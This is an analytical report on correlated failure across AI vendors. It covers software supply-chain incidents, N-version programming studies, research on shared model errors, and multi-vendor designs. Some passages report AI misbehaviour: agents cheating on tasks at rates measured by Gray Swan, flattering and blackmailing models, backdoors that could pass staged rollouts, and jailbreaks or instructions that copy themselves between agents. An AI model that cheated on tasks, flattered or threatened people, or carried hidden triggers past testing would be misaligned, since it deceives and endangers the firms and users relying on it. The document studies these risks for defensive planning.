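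In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers put a backdoor into official updates of Orion, a network management program, and used it to enter customers' systems and move through them. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that victims did not understand the extent of the intrusion until well after the security company FireEye reported it. An organisation using a different program would have avoided this backdoor, but running both would have given attackers two suppliers through which they could get in. Gateways that route requests to AI models carry a similar risk.

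Waiting to install updates protects a firm only if someone else finds the fault in the meantime. FireEye's report came in December, about nine months after the first infected updates, so a customer that always waited a month would still have installed an infected one. The same policy would probably have worked with XZ, because Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the first bad release.

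### Which kind of diversity would have helped

These incidents give some support to both sides of the argument over Windows. A mix of operating systems would have limited the CrowdStrike failure and the XZ backdoor to some of a firm's machines, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. It would not have stopped Log4Shell, because Java programs run on every major operating system. Geer and colleagues' focus on Windows also seems too narrow now. More than 99% of Windows machines kept working during the CrowdStrike failure on 19 July 2024, and the firms that suffered also shared a much less visible component, CrowdStrike's security software.

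Automated diversity would not have prevented any of these four incidents. CrowdStrike's failure involved no attacker, Log4Shell let attackers misuse a feature that worked as its developers had written it, and the backdoors in XZ and Orion were part of the software. But these incidents are a biased sample, because famous failures are the ones that got past the usual defences, and people rarely report attacks that memory randomisation stopped.

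For AI, the trust attack may be the most useful part of the Schneider report. If a firm's agents run on three vendors' models and act on one another's messages without checking them, an attacker can try all three models and needs to succeed against only one. The report's remedy was to give each machine only the access it needs, which works just as well for agents.

### Staged rollout and rollback

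A firm can roll out a new model version in stages, giving it 1% of the work, then 10%, then all of it. This works well for obvious faults. CrowdStrike's faulty rule would have crashed the first machines that received it, and a rollout that stopped at 1% would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

Rare or subtle faults are harder to catch. Suppose a new version misroutes one email in 10,000 that the old version would have routed correctly. At the volume that Claude handles for Barclays, a 1% trial covers 1,200 emails a day, so the fault has only an 11% chance of occurring on the first day. The trial would have to run for 25 days to have a 95% chance of producing even one case, and someone would still have to notice it. After a full rollout, the fault would cause 12 errors a day.

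A staged rollout also reveals only the faults that something triggers. CrowdStrike had released the version of Falcon with the mismatch in stages, and four rules of the same type then worked without trouble. A model with a backdoor could also pass every stage if nothing triggered the backdoor. A trial doesn't help either if people measure the wrong thing. OpenAI found this with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which did well with its first small group of users.

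Rolling back a hosted model is in one respect easier than rolling back software on customers' machines, because every customer gets the earlier version as soon as the vendor restores it, with no crashed computers to repair. A customer can also switch back on its own if the vendor still offers the old version and the customer has kept the prompts and tests for it.

Going back to an earlier version of a model does not undo the newer version's work. If a coding agent has made faulty changes for a week, those changes stay in the firm's software after the rollback. The firm needs a record of which version did which work to know what to recheck. It should also practise the rollback, for example by running a day's work on the previous version every few months.

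### Pinning a model version

Pinning means fixing the exact version of a component so that it changes only when the user chooses. It would have protected users of XZ. It did not protect CrowdStrike's customers, because they could pin the program but not the rules. Customers of a hosted model have a similar problem, because naming a version fixes the weights but not the software around them. The drops in Claude's quality in 2025 and 2026 arose in that surrounding software.

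Even when pinning works, it can delay fixes, and Google partly blames it for the slow response to Log4Shell. Java developers commonly name an exact version of each component, so someone has to edit each package before a fix can reach it. JavaScript developers more often accept a range of versions and get fixes automatically, along with any new faults. The same happens to a firm that sets its software to use a vendor's latest model. For important work, it is probably better to pin the model version and test each new one as soon as it comes out.

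A firm can keep running an old copy of Log4j, however unwise that is, but it can pin a hosted model only until the vendor or a government withdraws that version. With an open-weight model, the firm can keep using the same version, though it may have to find and fix the faults itself.

### Inventories of AI components

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and where they came from. None of the SBOM users the Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to had found Log4j by searching their SBOMs, although good SBOMs would in theory have made this possible. The lists often lacked version numbers and described components inconsistently, which made them hard to search automatically.

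Governments have since tried to fix these problems and extend the lists to AI. In June 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out the idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2025). Detailed guidance published in May 2026 groups the recommended information into seven clusters, which cover the list itself, the whole system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

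Several entries would help a firm that wants to know which models it depends on:

- The name, version and producer of each model, including any company that fine-tuned it.
- The model's lineage, such as an earlier model that developers fine-tuned or distilled to make it. Two products with different names could turn out to share an ancestor and perhaps its faults.
- The outside services that the system calls. A bank could learn from this that its document software sends text to Claude.
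- The date of the last update to the system, including updates to software around the model.
- A hash of the model file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash.

The hash is useful for an open-weight model because a firm can calculate it from its own copy and compare. A customer of a hosted model has no file to check and must trust the hash the vendor reports. The weights stayed the same during the Claude Code faults of 2026, so even a correct hash would not have changed, though the update date would have if Anthropic had kept such a list up to date.

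The guidance is meant for cybersecurity, so it leaves out some information a firm needs to assess its dependence on a model. Its 13 entries for models don't include a retirement date, and a list of components can't show which work would stop if one of them were unavailable. A firm would have to add both itself.

The G7 guidance is voluntary, but in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects it to help firms meet some duties under the EU's AI Act that will be binding once they take effect. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency ANSSI, says the guidance will probably change as AI develops.

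In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 partner agencies also updated the general standard for software. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) applies to AI and cloud software, but does not cover any extra information these may need. It adds hashes and asks authors to mark missing information as unknown, which should make the lists easier to search than they were in 2021. But nobody seems to have shown yet that an AI inventory has helped a firm respond to a real incident.

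### Faults without a readable patch

Engineers can read ordinary software if they have the code. Once they understood Log4Shell, they could delete the file with the flawed feature and know that it was gone. Freund could trace which instructions the XZ backdoor ran. A customer of a hosted model cannot inspect the weights, and even the vendor has no line of code to delete when a model flatters users or fakes results. The vendor can train the model further, but then has to test it to find out whether the fault is gone or only rarer.

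Freund's clue was that the XZ backdoor's extra computation slowed down logins. This clue would probably be missing too if the backdoor were in a model's weights, because the server does about the same amount of calculation for each token whatever the weights contain.

A vendor can also put a filter in front of the model, as Anthropic did with the classifier it added to Fable 5. Some firms responded to the Log4j flaw in a similar way, using web firewalls to block suspicious requests. The firewalls helped for a while but left the flaw in place, and attackers could look for wording the firewalls missed.

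Limits on what a compromised system can reach carry over better to AI agents. A server that could not make outbound connections could not fetch an attacker's code, even if nobody knew it contained Log4j. A firm can restrict its agents in the same way. The limits keep working when the vendor changes the model, as long as the firm enforces them through its own network and account permissions rather than the model's instructions.

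## Whether models from different vendors fail independently

Adding another vendor's model protects a firm against errors only if the two models go wrong on different cases. Engineers have relied on the same assumption in ordinary software since the late 1970s, under the name N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. A computer then runs every version on each input and takes the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, the majority fails on about three inputs in a million. Airbus controlled the slats and flaps on the A310's wings with a two-version system that disconnected if the programs disagreed.

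### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of a program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and then ran on a million more. It produced 241 yes-or-no results for each input, and failed on that input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

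Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In fact, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all appeared at both universities, so the students had not simply picked up the same bad habits from the same teachers. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Even the student with the most professional experience of systems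 of this kind made several of the same mistakes.

Supporters of N-version programming blamed the students' methods. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led study had reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended. The 1986 experiment covered only one problem and programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for all software.

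In their experiment, voting among three versions still reduced failures a lot, but far less than the theory had predicted. The average program failed on 0.07% of inputs and the average group of three on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for groups of three would have been about 0.0001%.

### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Programs in the experiment often failed on the same input because of different faults, which could be in unrelated parts of the code. Eckhardt and Lee had explained in 1985 that this can happen because some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others.

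Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. Two versions written separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

P(both fail) = E(θ²) = (Eθ)² + Var(θ)

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (Eθ)², with no variance term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in any realistic case the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though nobody copied anything.

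Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5. An average version fails on 5.9% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.059², or 0.35%, of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or about 2.5%, of inputs, which is about seven times as many. The error correlation r is 0.39. When one version fails, the other also fails 43% of the time.

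In this example, the majority of three versions fails on 5.0% of inputs, only slightly less often than a single version. If the versions failed independently, the figure would be 1.0%. Voting doesn't help on a hard input because each version has a 50% chance of failing, and so does the majority of three. If θ were above 0.5 on some inputs, adding versions would make the majority fail more often on those inputs.

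Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately different methods can do better. If method A and method B each have their own chance of failing on a given input, then:

P(both fail) = E(θ_A) × E(θ_B) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for B tend to be easy for A, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. In the table, 10% of inputs are still hard for each program and each fails on 5.9% overall, and only the overlap between the two sets of hard inputs changes.

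| Inputs that are hard for both programs | Both fail |
|---|---|
| All of the hard inputs | 2.5% |
| Half of them | 1.3% |
| A tenth of them (the same as independence) | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

A second vendor therefore helps a firm less the more the two models tend to fail on the same inputs. The firm can infer little about that overlap from the fact that the vendors are different companies.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

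In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI models instead of students. They used 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, in five coding tools. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests.

Across a million inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, whereas about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the programming language made almost no difference. Shape of Code counted between 424 and 426 joint failures within each of the three languages. Since there were only 429 in total, nearly the same inputs must have caused them in every language.

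Voting helped here too. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average and a group of three on 131, and 68% of all possible groups of three never failed. Ron and colleagues call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The averages obscure large differences between groups, though. The published totals are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs sharing a weakness that roughly 425 inputs exposed. If so, a group with at most one of those programs almost never failed, while a group with two or three of them failed on nearly all of those inputs. A firm choosing three programs at random would have had about a 30% chance of getting two or more with the weakness, and the 200 entry tests would not have revealed it.

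The agents' programs failed less often than the students' on their own (0.04% of inputs against 0.07%) but about three times as often in groups of three (0.013% against 0.004%). One shared weakness accounts for most of the higher failure rate in groups, so another task could well give a different result. Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and a clearer one might have prevented them. Knight and Leveson, who had debugged the same specification beforehand, did not think ambiguity explained the students' shared faults.

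### How often language models give the same wrong answer

Programs are a narrow test, and most of what firms ask of models has no specification. Kim and colleagues compared models on a much wider range of questions, using three datasets:

- 349 models, mostly open-weight, answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.
- 71 models, many of them proprietary, answered 14,042 questions on HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford.
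- 20 models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of these pairs themselves for comparison.

On HELM, when two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Each question has three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would produce 33% agreement. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong answers, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

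Kim and colleagues then examined which pairs of models agreed most on their errors. On Hugging Face, having the same developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points and having the same architecture by about eight. On HELM, whose models are closer to what large firms buy, having the same developer added only two points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A firm that chooses the best model from each of two vendors, as most would, therefore gets a pair whose errors are more alike than usual.

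Part of this agreement may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the correct answer, and the comparison will count it as a shared error. Some wrong answers are also much more plausible than others, so models can agree on them more often than they would by random guessing, even without a common cause inside the models.

At least one pair is hard to explain this way. Google's text-unicorn and a Palmyra model from the company Writer both got about 22% of the HELM questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who compared the two models' answers would have caught almost none of these errors.

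The same correlation distorts the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had the best model from each provider grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. This overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own provider. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were wrong.

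Goel and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions with a different measure. They measured how much more two models' answers agree than their accuracies alone would predict. They counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement and took into account the probability each model gave each answer. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. So a firm can't assume that a judge from another vendor is neutral.

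Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms advertising the same job. Each firm picked a model at random to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and the models may all have been right to rank them low, so the result measures the similarity of the rankings rather than their errors.

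These models are old now, and whether the pattern still holds for the frontier models of late 2026 is an open question. But if errors do become more alike as accuracy rises, newer models would have more correlated errors.

### Shared mistakes or hard questions

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this counts as monoculture. Nikhil Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues.

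Jo and colleagues object that two models can both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones without having anything else in common, as Eckhardt and Lee's model suggests. They reanalysed the data from HELM and Hugging Face with a statistical method from educational testing, which estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. They then measured only the correlation that these estimates could not explain. Most of the original correlation disappeared, and some pairs of models went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

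That might mean the models are more independent than earlier work suggested. However, the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, which probably have much in common, their errors looked almost uncorrelated because the method attributed shared mistakes to hard questions. As the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The same thing happened with simple models that predicted people's incomes. If all the models on HELM share a weakness, this method can't detect it. Jo and colleagues could not tell from these two experiments whether the models were more independent or the method was hiding their shared mistakes.

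They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of answers look independent. A measurement of monoculture can therefore be interpreted only if its baseline is stated.

Which baseline a firm should use depends on what it wants to know. In the example with easy and hard inputs, difficulty explains every joint failure, so an adjusted measure would show no monoculture, even though the two programs would fail together seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A firm that wants to know how often its reviewer will miss what its worker missed needs the unadjusted joint failure rate. The adjusted figure is more useful for deciding whether to look for a less similar model, because if difficulty explains all the joint failures, switching to another vendor's model of the same general kind will not help much.

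The same problem affects the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found between three vendors' forecasting errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events and subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) from each forecast. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But some events are close to unpredictable. If three forecasters each give heads about a 50% chance on a coin toss, their errors will be almost identical even though none of them made a mistake.

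Unpredictability can't fully explain the models' errors, because the human forecasters' combined forecasts on the same questions were much more accurate than any model's. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, and averaging their forecasts would not remove that bias.

### What different vendors' models have in common

Several shared causes could produce these correlations, and they call for different remedies.

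**Training data.** Spiro points out that all the major vendors train on large parts of the public internet. Anything missing or wrong there is likely to be missing or wrong in all their models. Cohen and colleagues' work on shared datasets showed that retraining can't fill such gaps. If k models learn from separate samples, and each has probability q of getting a certain case wrong, the chance that they all get it wrong is q^k, which shrinks quickly as k grows. With one shared sample, the amount of data needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the reliability required. In Cohen and colleagues' simplest example, each tenfold cut in the chance of joint failure takes extra data equal to about 2.3 times the original sample. The proof concerns simple yes-or-no classifiers, and no vendor trains on a random sample of the world, so it is more useful for understanding the problem than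 for estimating its size.

**Training methods.** Vendors also use similar architectures and train models on human ratings in similar ways, which Spiro suggests may push the models towards the same habits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information similarly.

**Other models' outputs.** A model trained on another model's answers can learn its mistakes. xAI trained Grok partly on OpenAI's outputs, as emerged in the Cursor dispute, so a firm using Grok to check GPT may have a less independent reviewer than it thinks. Models could also pick up each other's mistakes unintentionally, from model-written text on the public internet.

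Different vendors may sell products built on the same underlying model. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. Every insurer whose software uses that model could make the same error in its estimates, whichever vendor supplied the software. Fine-tuning and differences between customers may change how much the error costs, but they don't remove it.

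Two models with unrelated errors can still fail together if they run in the same data centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that AI agents run on, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026). *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that the infrastructure is more concentrated than the model vendors, and that no single firm can see or remove the shared dependency on its own. The near-simultaneous outages of 3 September 2026 showed that a common cause is hard to establish even afterwards.

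Insurers have begun to take these links seriously, since their business relies on customers not all claiming at once. In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, which warns that seemingly independent AI systems can share underlying weaknesses (University of St. Gallen, *AI Resilience*, 2026). The report distinguishes concentration, where many firms rely on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, from correlation, where separate systems fail in similar ways because they share data, architecture or decision logic. Cueto (2026) notes in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* that correlation is harder to see, because it can happen without an outage and might first appear as a pattern of complaints or lawsuits at unconnected companies.

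The distinction is useful, but the report only collects expert opinion from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that the report does not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. An insurer also has some interest in drawing attention to risks, although Zurich says insurance can't absorb every systemic loss.

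*Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more optimistic about outages, saying that most developers of AI applications keep backups running with other providers, so one provider's failure would not take down every application. That may be true of specialist developers, but it is hard to reconcile with the six months or more that most executives in IBM's survey expected switching to take.

Firms could better judge their exposure to correlated failure if they knew who supplied whom. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues are trying to document how models, data, chips and money move between AI organisations in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), because these relationships remain poorly recorded. Until such maps exist, customers mostly have to ask their vendors, who may not want to answer.

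### Whether alignment faults differ more than factual errors

Models from different vendors learn from much the same text, so similar factual errors are not surprising. Tendencies such as cheating depend more on later training, for which each vendor builds its own environments and rewards. That is a reason to expect such tendencies to differ more between vendors than factual errors do, and the little evidence available supports this.

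In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

One of Google's two models cheats nearly eight times as often as the other, so the rate depends on the version as well as the vendor. A firm that switched from Astra to another vendor's model for diversity could end up with one that cheats ten or even eighty times as often.

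These rates do not show that the models cheat independently. If each scenario had the same number of runs, one scenario would make up 4% of all runs. Fable's 4.1% could then come almost entirely from one scenario in which it always cheats, and Neon's 8.0% from that scenario and one other, so Neon would cheat nearly every time Fable did. The models could also have these rates without ever cheating in the same scenario. To find out how much their cheating overlaps, a firm would need the results for each scenario, preferably on its own tasks.

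These gaps also can't be compared fairly with the figures for factual errors, because Gray Swan counts how often each model cheats, while Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. Nobody seems to have measured joint failure for both kinds of fault in the same models.

Research on how traits spread between models gives a further reason to expect differences between vendors. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues passed traits such as a preference for owls from one model to another through unrelated lists of numbers. Misalignment could spread the same way, but traits generally passed only between models that started from the same base model or from very closely matched ones.

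If that holds for frontier models, a hidden trait could pass easily between versions of one vendor's model, where one version often helps produce training data for the next. It would pass much less easily to a competitor's model, unless both suppliers had fine-tuned the same open-weight model.

The barrier applies only to traits hidden in unrelated data. Any model can learn to cheat from examples that openly show cheating, whoever wrote them. Other vendors presumably train on much of the same internet text that Anthropic blamed for Claude's blackmail. Vendors that reward models for passing automated tests create a similar incentive to cheat on those tests.

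An attacker can also create a common trigger, and models with quite different dispositions could all misbehave on the same day if it reached them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists universal jailbreaks that work on many vendors' models, malicious instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent, and flaws in widely adopted standards such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools.

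The most serious misbehaviour is also the rarest, so it is almost impossible to check whether two models misbehave independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for software that must almost never fail, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently. Suppose two vendors' models each do something seriously harmful in one task in 10,000. If these failures were independent, both models would fail on the same task one time in 100 million. With a correlation of only 0.1, both would fail on one task in 100,000, a thousand times as often. Even then, a firm would have to put about 300,000 tasks through both models to have a 95% chance of seeing them fail together at least once.

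## What multi-vendor designs protect against and what they cost

A firm can't show that two vendors' models will never do serious harm on the same task, but it may still want a second model in case its main vendor has an outage, lets its model get worse or withdraws it. How much the second model helps depends on the job the firm gives it.

### Five designs

**Failover** keeps a second model ready to do the same work. A gateway sends each request to the main model. If the model returns errors or takes too long, the gateway retries and then sends the request to the backup, using a prompt engineers have already tested on it. When the main model recovers, the gateway switches back. Agents are harder to move than single requests because an agent that stops halfway through changing a program may have edited some of the files. The backup therefore needs a record of what the agent had done and what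 it was about to do.

**Different vendors for different functions** is the design used by the three-vendor firm described earlier. Each department picks a model and builds prompts, tools and tests for it. This is the cheapest design to run because no model has to serve as a backup for another.

In **cross-vendor review**, a model from one vendor checks work done by a model from another. The reviewing model receives the finished work, usually with the original requirements, and lists the faults it finds. The model that did the work or a person corrects them, ordinary software runs the tests, and a person settles important disagreements.

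**Voting** puts the same question to three or more models. A program takes the majority answer, or passes the question to a person if there is no majority. This suits tasks with short answers, such as assigning a claim to a category. Two good reports rarely use the same words, so a vote on reports needs another model to judge which ones agree, and that model makes mistakes too.

**An open-weight reserve** is a model the firm can run itself. The firm downloads the weights, arranges for machines that can run them, adapts its prompts and tests the result every few months. If the hosted model becomes unavailable, engineers start the reserve and redirect the work to it. The switch takes minutes if the machines are already running, but could take weeks if the firm still has to find them.

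The ratings below are judgements, and they assume the firm has tested the design.

| Design | Outage | Silent decline | Misbehaviour | Vendor pressure | Government order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failover | Good: the backup takes over, unless both models share a data centre | Poor: the main model still answers, so nothing triggers the switch | Poor: misbehaviour produces no error message to trigger the switch | Good: the firm can leave quickly | Fair: the order may also cover the backup |
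| Different vendors for different functions | Fair: only one function stops | Fair: only one function gets worse | Fair: a bad model reaches only one function | Poor: each vendor can still stop the function it supplies | Fair: an order against one vendor stops one function |
| Cross-vendor review | Poor: reviewed work needs both models | Fair: the reviewer may start finding more faults | Fair: the reviewer may object to what the worker did | Poor: the reviewer is not set up to do the work | Poor: the reviewer is not set up to do the work |
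| Voting | Good: the remaining models carry on | Good: the others can outvote a model that gets worse | Fair: a vote can reject an answer but can't undo an action | Good: the firm loses one voter | Fair: one order could cover several voters |
| Open-weight reserve | Fair: it works, but may start slowly | Fair: its weights never change, so the firm can compare the hosted model with it | Poor: it sits idle until someone notices the problem | Good: no vendor can withdraw it | Good: an order to a vendor can't recall the weights, though a government could ban their use |

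Adding a second vendor reduces downtime if it serves as a failover, but increases it if its model must review the first vendor's work. At the uptimes that Anthropic and OpenAI reported for their APIs in the summer of 2026, work that needs both would stop for about 12 hours in 90 days, slightly more than with Anthropic alone. Work that can use either would stop for 23 seconds if their outages were independent. The outages of 3 September 2026 suggest that they may not be, so the true figure could be much higher.

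Failover can also help against a silent decline if the firm tests its main model regularly and switches when the score drops. A firm can combine designs, for example by preparing its reviewer to take over the worker's job.

An open-weight backup model has to be good enough to use. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested models from six companies, not including Anthropic, on 3,076 medical questions. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 86.8% correctly, compared with 88.3% for the best model tested, and cost a seventh as much. It has 284 billion parameters, so a firm would need specialised servers to run it.

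Smaller models may do worse at work than they did in this test. When the researchers repeated some of the questions without answer choices, average accuracy on them fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the lead of larger models over smaller ones from the same company grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Most office tasks come without answer choices, so a firm should test a reserve model on its own work before relying on it.

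### Experiments on cross-vendor review

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each solve 116 medium and hard programming problems, then had each model review both sets of solutions. The reviewer could not run the code and had to return either the original program or a new version. Hidden tests then checked whether the returned program worked.

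| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude fixed 26 of GPT's programs and broke 5 when it reviewed them, while GPT fixed 3 of Claude's and broke 13. In one case GPT replaced a working solution with a new one that failed. A firm can reduce this risk by limiting the reviewer to comments, or by keeping the original unless the new version passes the tests.

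GPT also improved its own programs by 13 points, so most of the 18-point gain from Claude's review didn't require a second vendor. The rest may reflect that Claude was the better programmer. Claude solved two more problems by writing the code itself, without review, than by reviewing GPT's code, and at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem against $0.44).

A second experiment, in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), had AI models review 30 code samples, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. The best mixed pair, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, found 85 of the 150 errors, while the best same-model pair, two reviews by Claude, found 64. The worst mixed pair found 67, and the worst same-model pair found 45.

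But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces where every review succeeded, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 may just have been a better reviewer than Claude. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a third vendor, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

Claude and GPT-5.4 also missed more of the same errors than chance would predict. In the best mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both models, but 65 did, an error correlation of about 0.3.

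Reviewers from other vendors also reported nearly four problems per review that matched no planted error. Some of these may have been real faults, but in others the reviewer wrongly reported that a feature or tool did not exist. The exact numbers are uncertain, because Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output and relied on a program to match findings to errors.

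Models from different vendors can still make similar mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking? (2026)*, the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The largest improvement, 10 points, came from pairing two models of the same family, one of which was much more willing to commit to a verdict. The experiment compared only six arrangements, so this may not hold generally.

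In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a product that requires the reviewer to come from a different vendor than the writer. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote programs and GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed them. The faulty programs were hard to catch because they had all passed the tests the writer could see and failed hidden ones. The reviewer caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in eight, but the eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct programs. At those eight-reading rates, if one program in ten is faulty, about five out of six flags would be false alarms.

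A stronger model from the same vendor as the model that wrote the programs caught only about 4% of the faulty programs and flagged 3.3% of the correct ones. These figures count only objections the reviewer rated serious enough to block the program. When Dong counted every objection, the same-vendor model caught more faulty programs than the cross-vendor one (59% against 35%) but raised more false alarms. The result depends heavily on how readily each model blocks a program, so it doesn't show which vendor's model is better at finding faults.

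Ordinary software may be a more independent reviewer than a second model. In another of Dong's tests, a validation program caught 92 of 140 faulty data items and the model caught 65. Together they caught 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses were independent. When Dong tested reports of scientific results, a program that traced each number to its source flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their own records. It missed all 25 in which the report and the records contained the same false result, but the model flagged 23 of those.

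People and models also catch different faults. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off? (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that people had identified before a change went into the software, and 64.2% of those identified only afterwards. A review cost about $3. A firm that already has human reviewers could gain a lot from adding one model from any vendor.

### Experiments on voting

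Voting among models rarely beats the best single model. The table includes the medical questions from Nananukul and Kejriwal, questions from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law? (2026)*, bioengineering questions from *BioEVAL (2026)*, and medical questions that small models answered in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other (2026)*.

| Questions | Voters | Majority vote | Best single model |
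|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All 12 models | 88.0% | 88.3% |
| Medical | Best group of four | 89.4% | 88.3% |
| Colombian law | All 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Bioengineering | Best group of five | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Medical, small models | Best group of three | 78.9% | 77.7% |

Every gain in the table comes from the best of many groups, so a firm that chooses its voting models in advance should expect a smaller gain. On the larger set of medical questions, the best group of four cost 3.1 times as much as the best single model, and using all 12 cost 10.2 times as much.

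In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tested every group of three from a pool of 30 models. The three models' combined vote beat the group's best member in only 10% of groups. That comparison is slightly unfair to the vote, since a firm doesn't know in advance which model will do best. When Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the vote won in 19% of groups.

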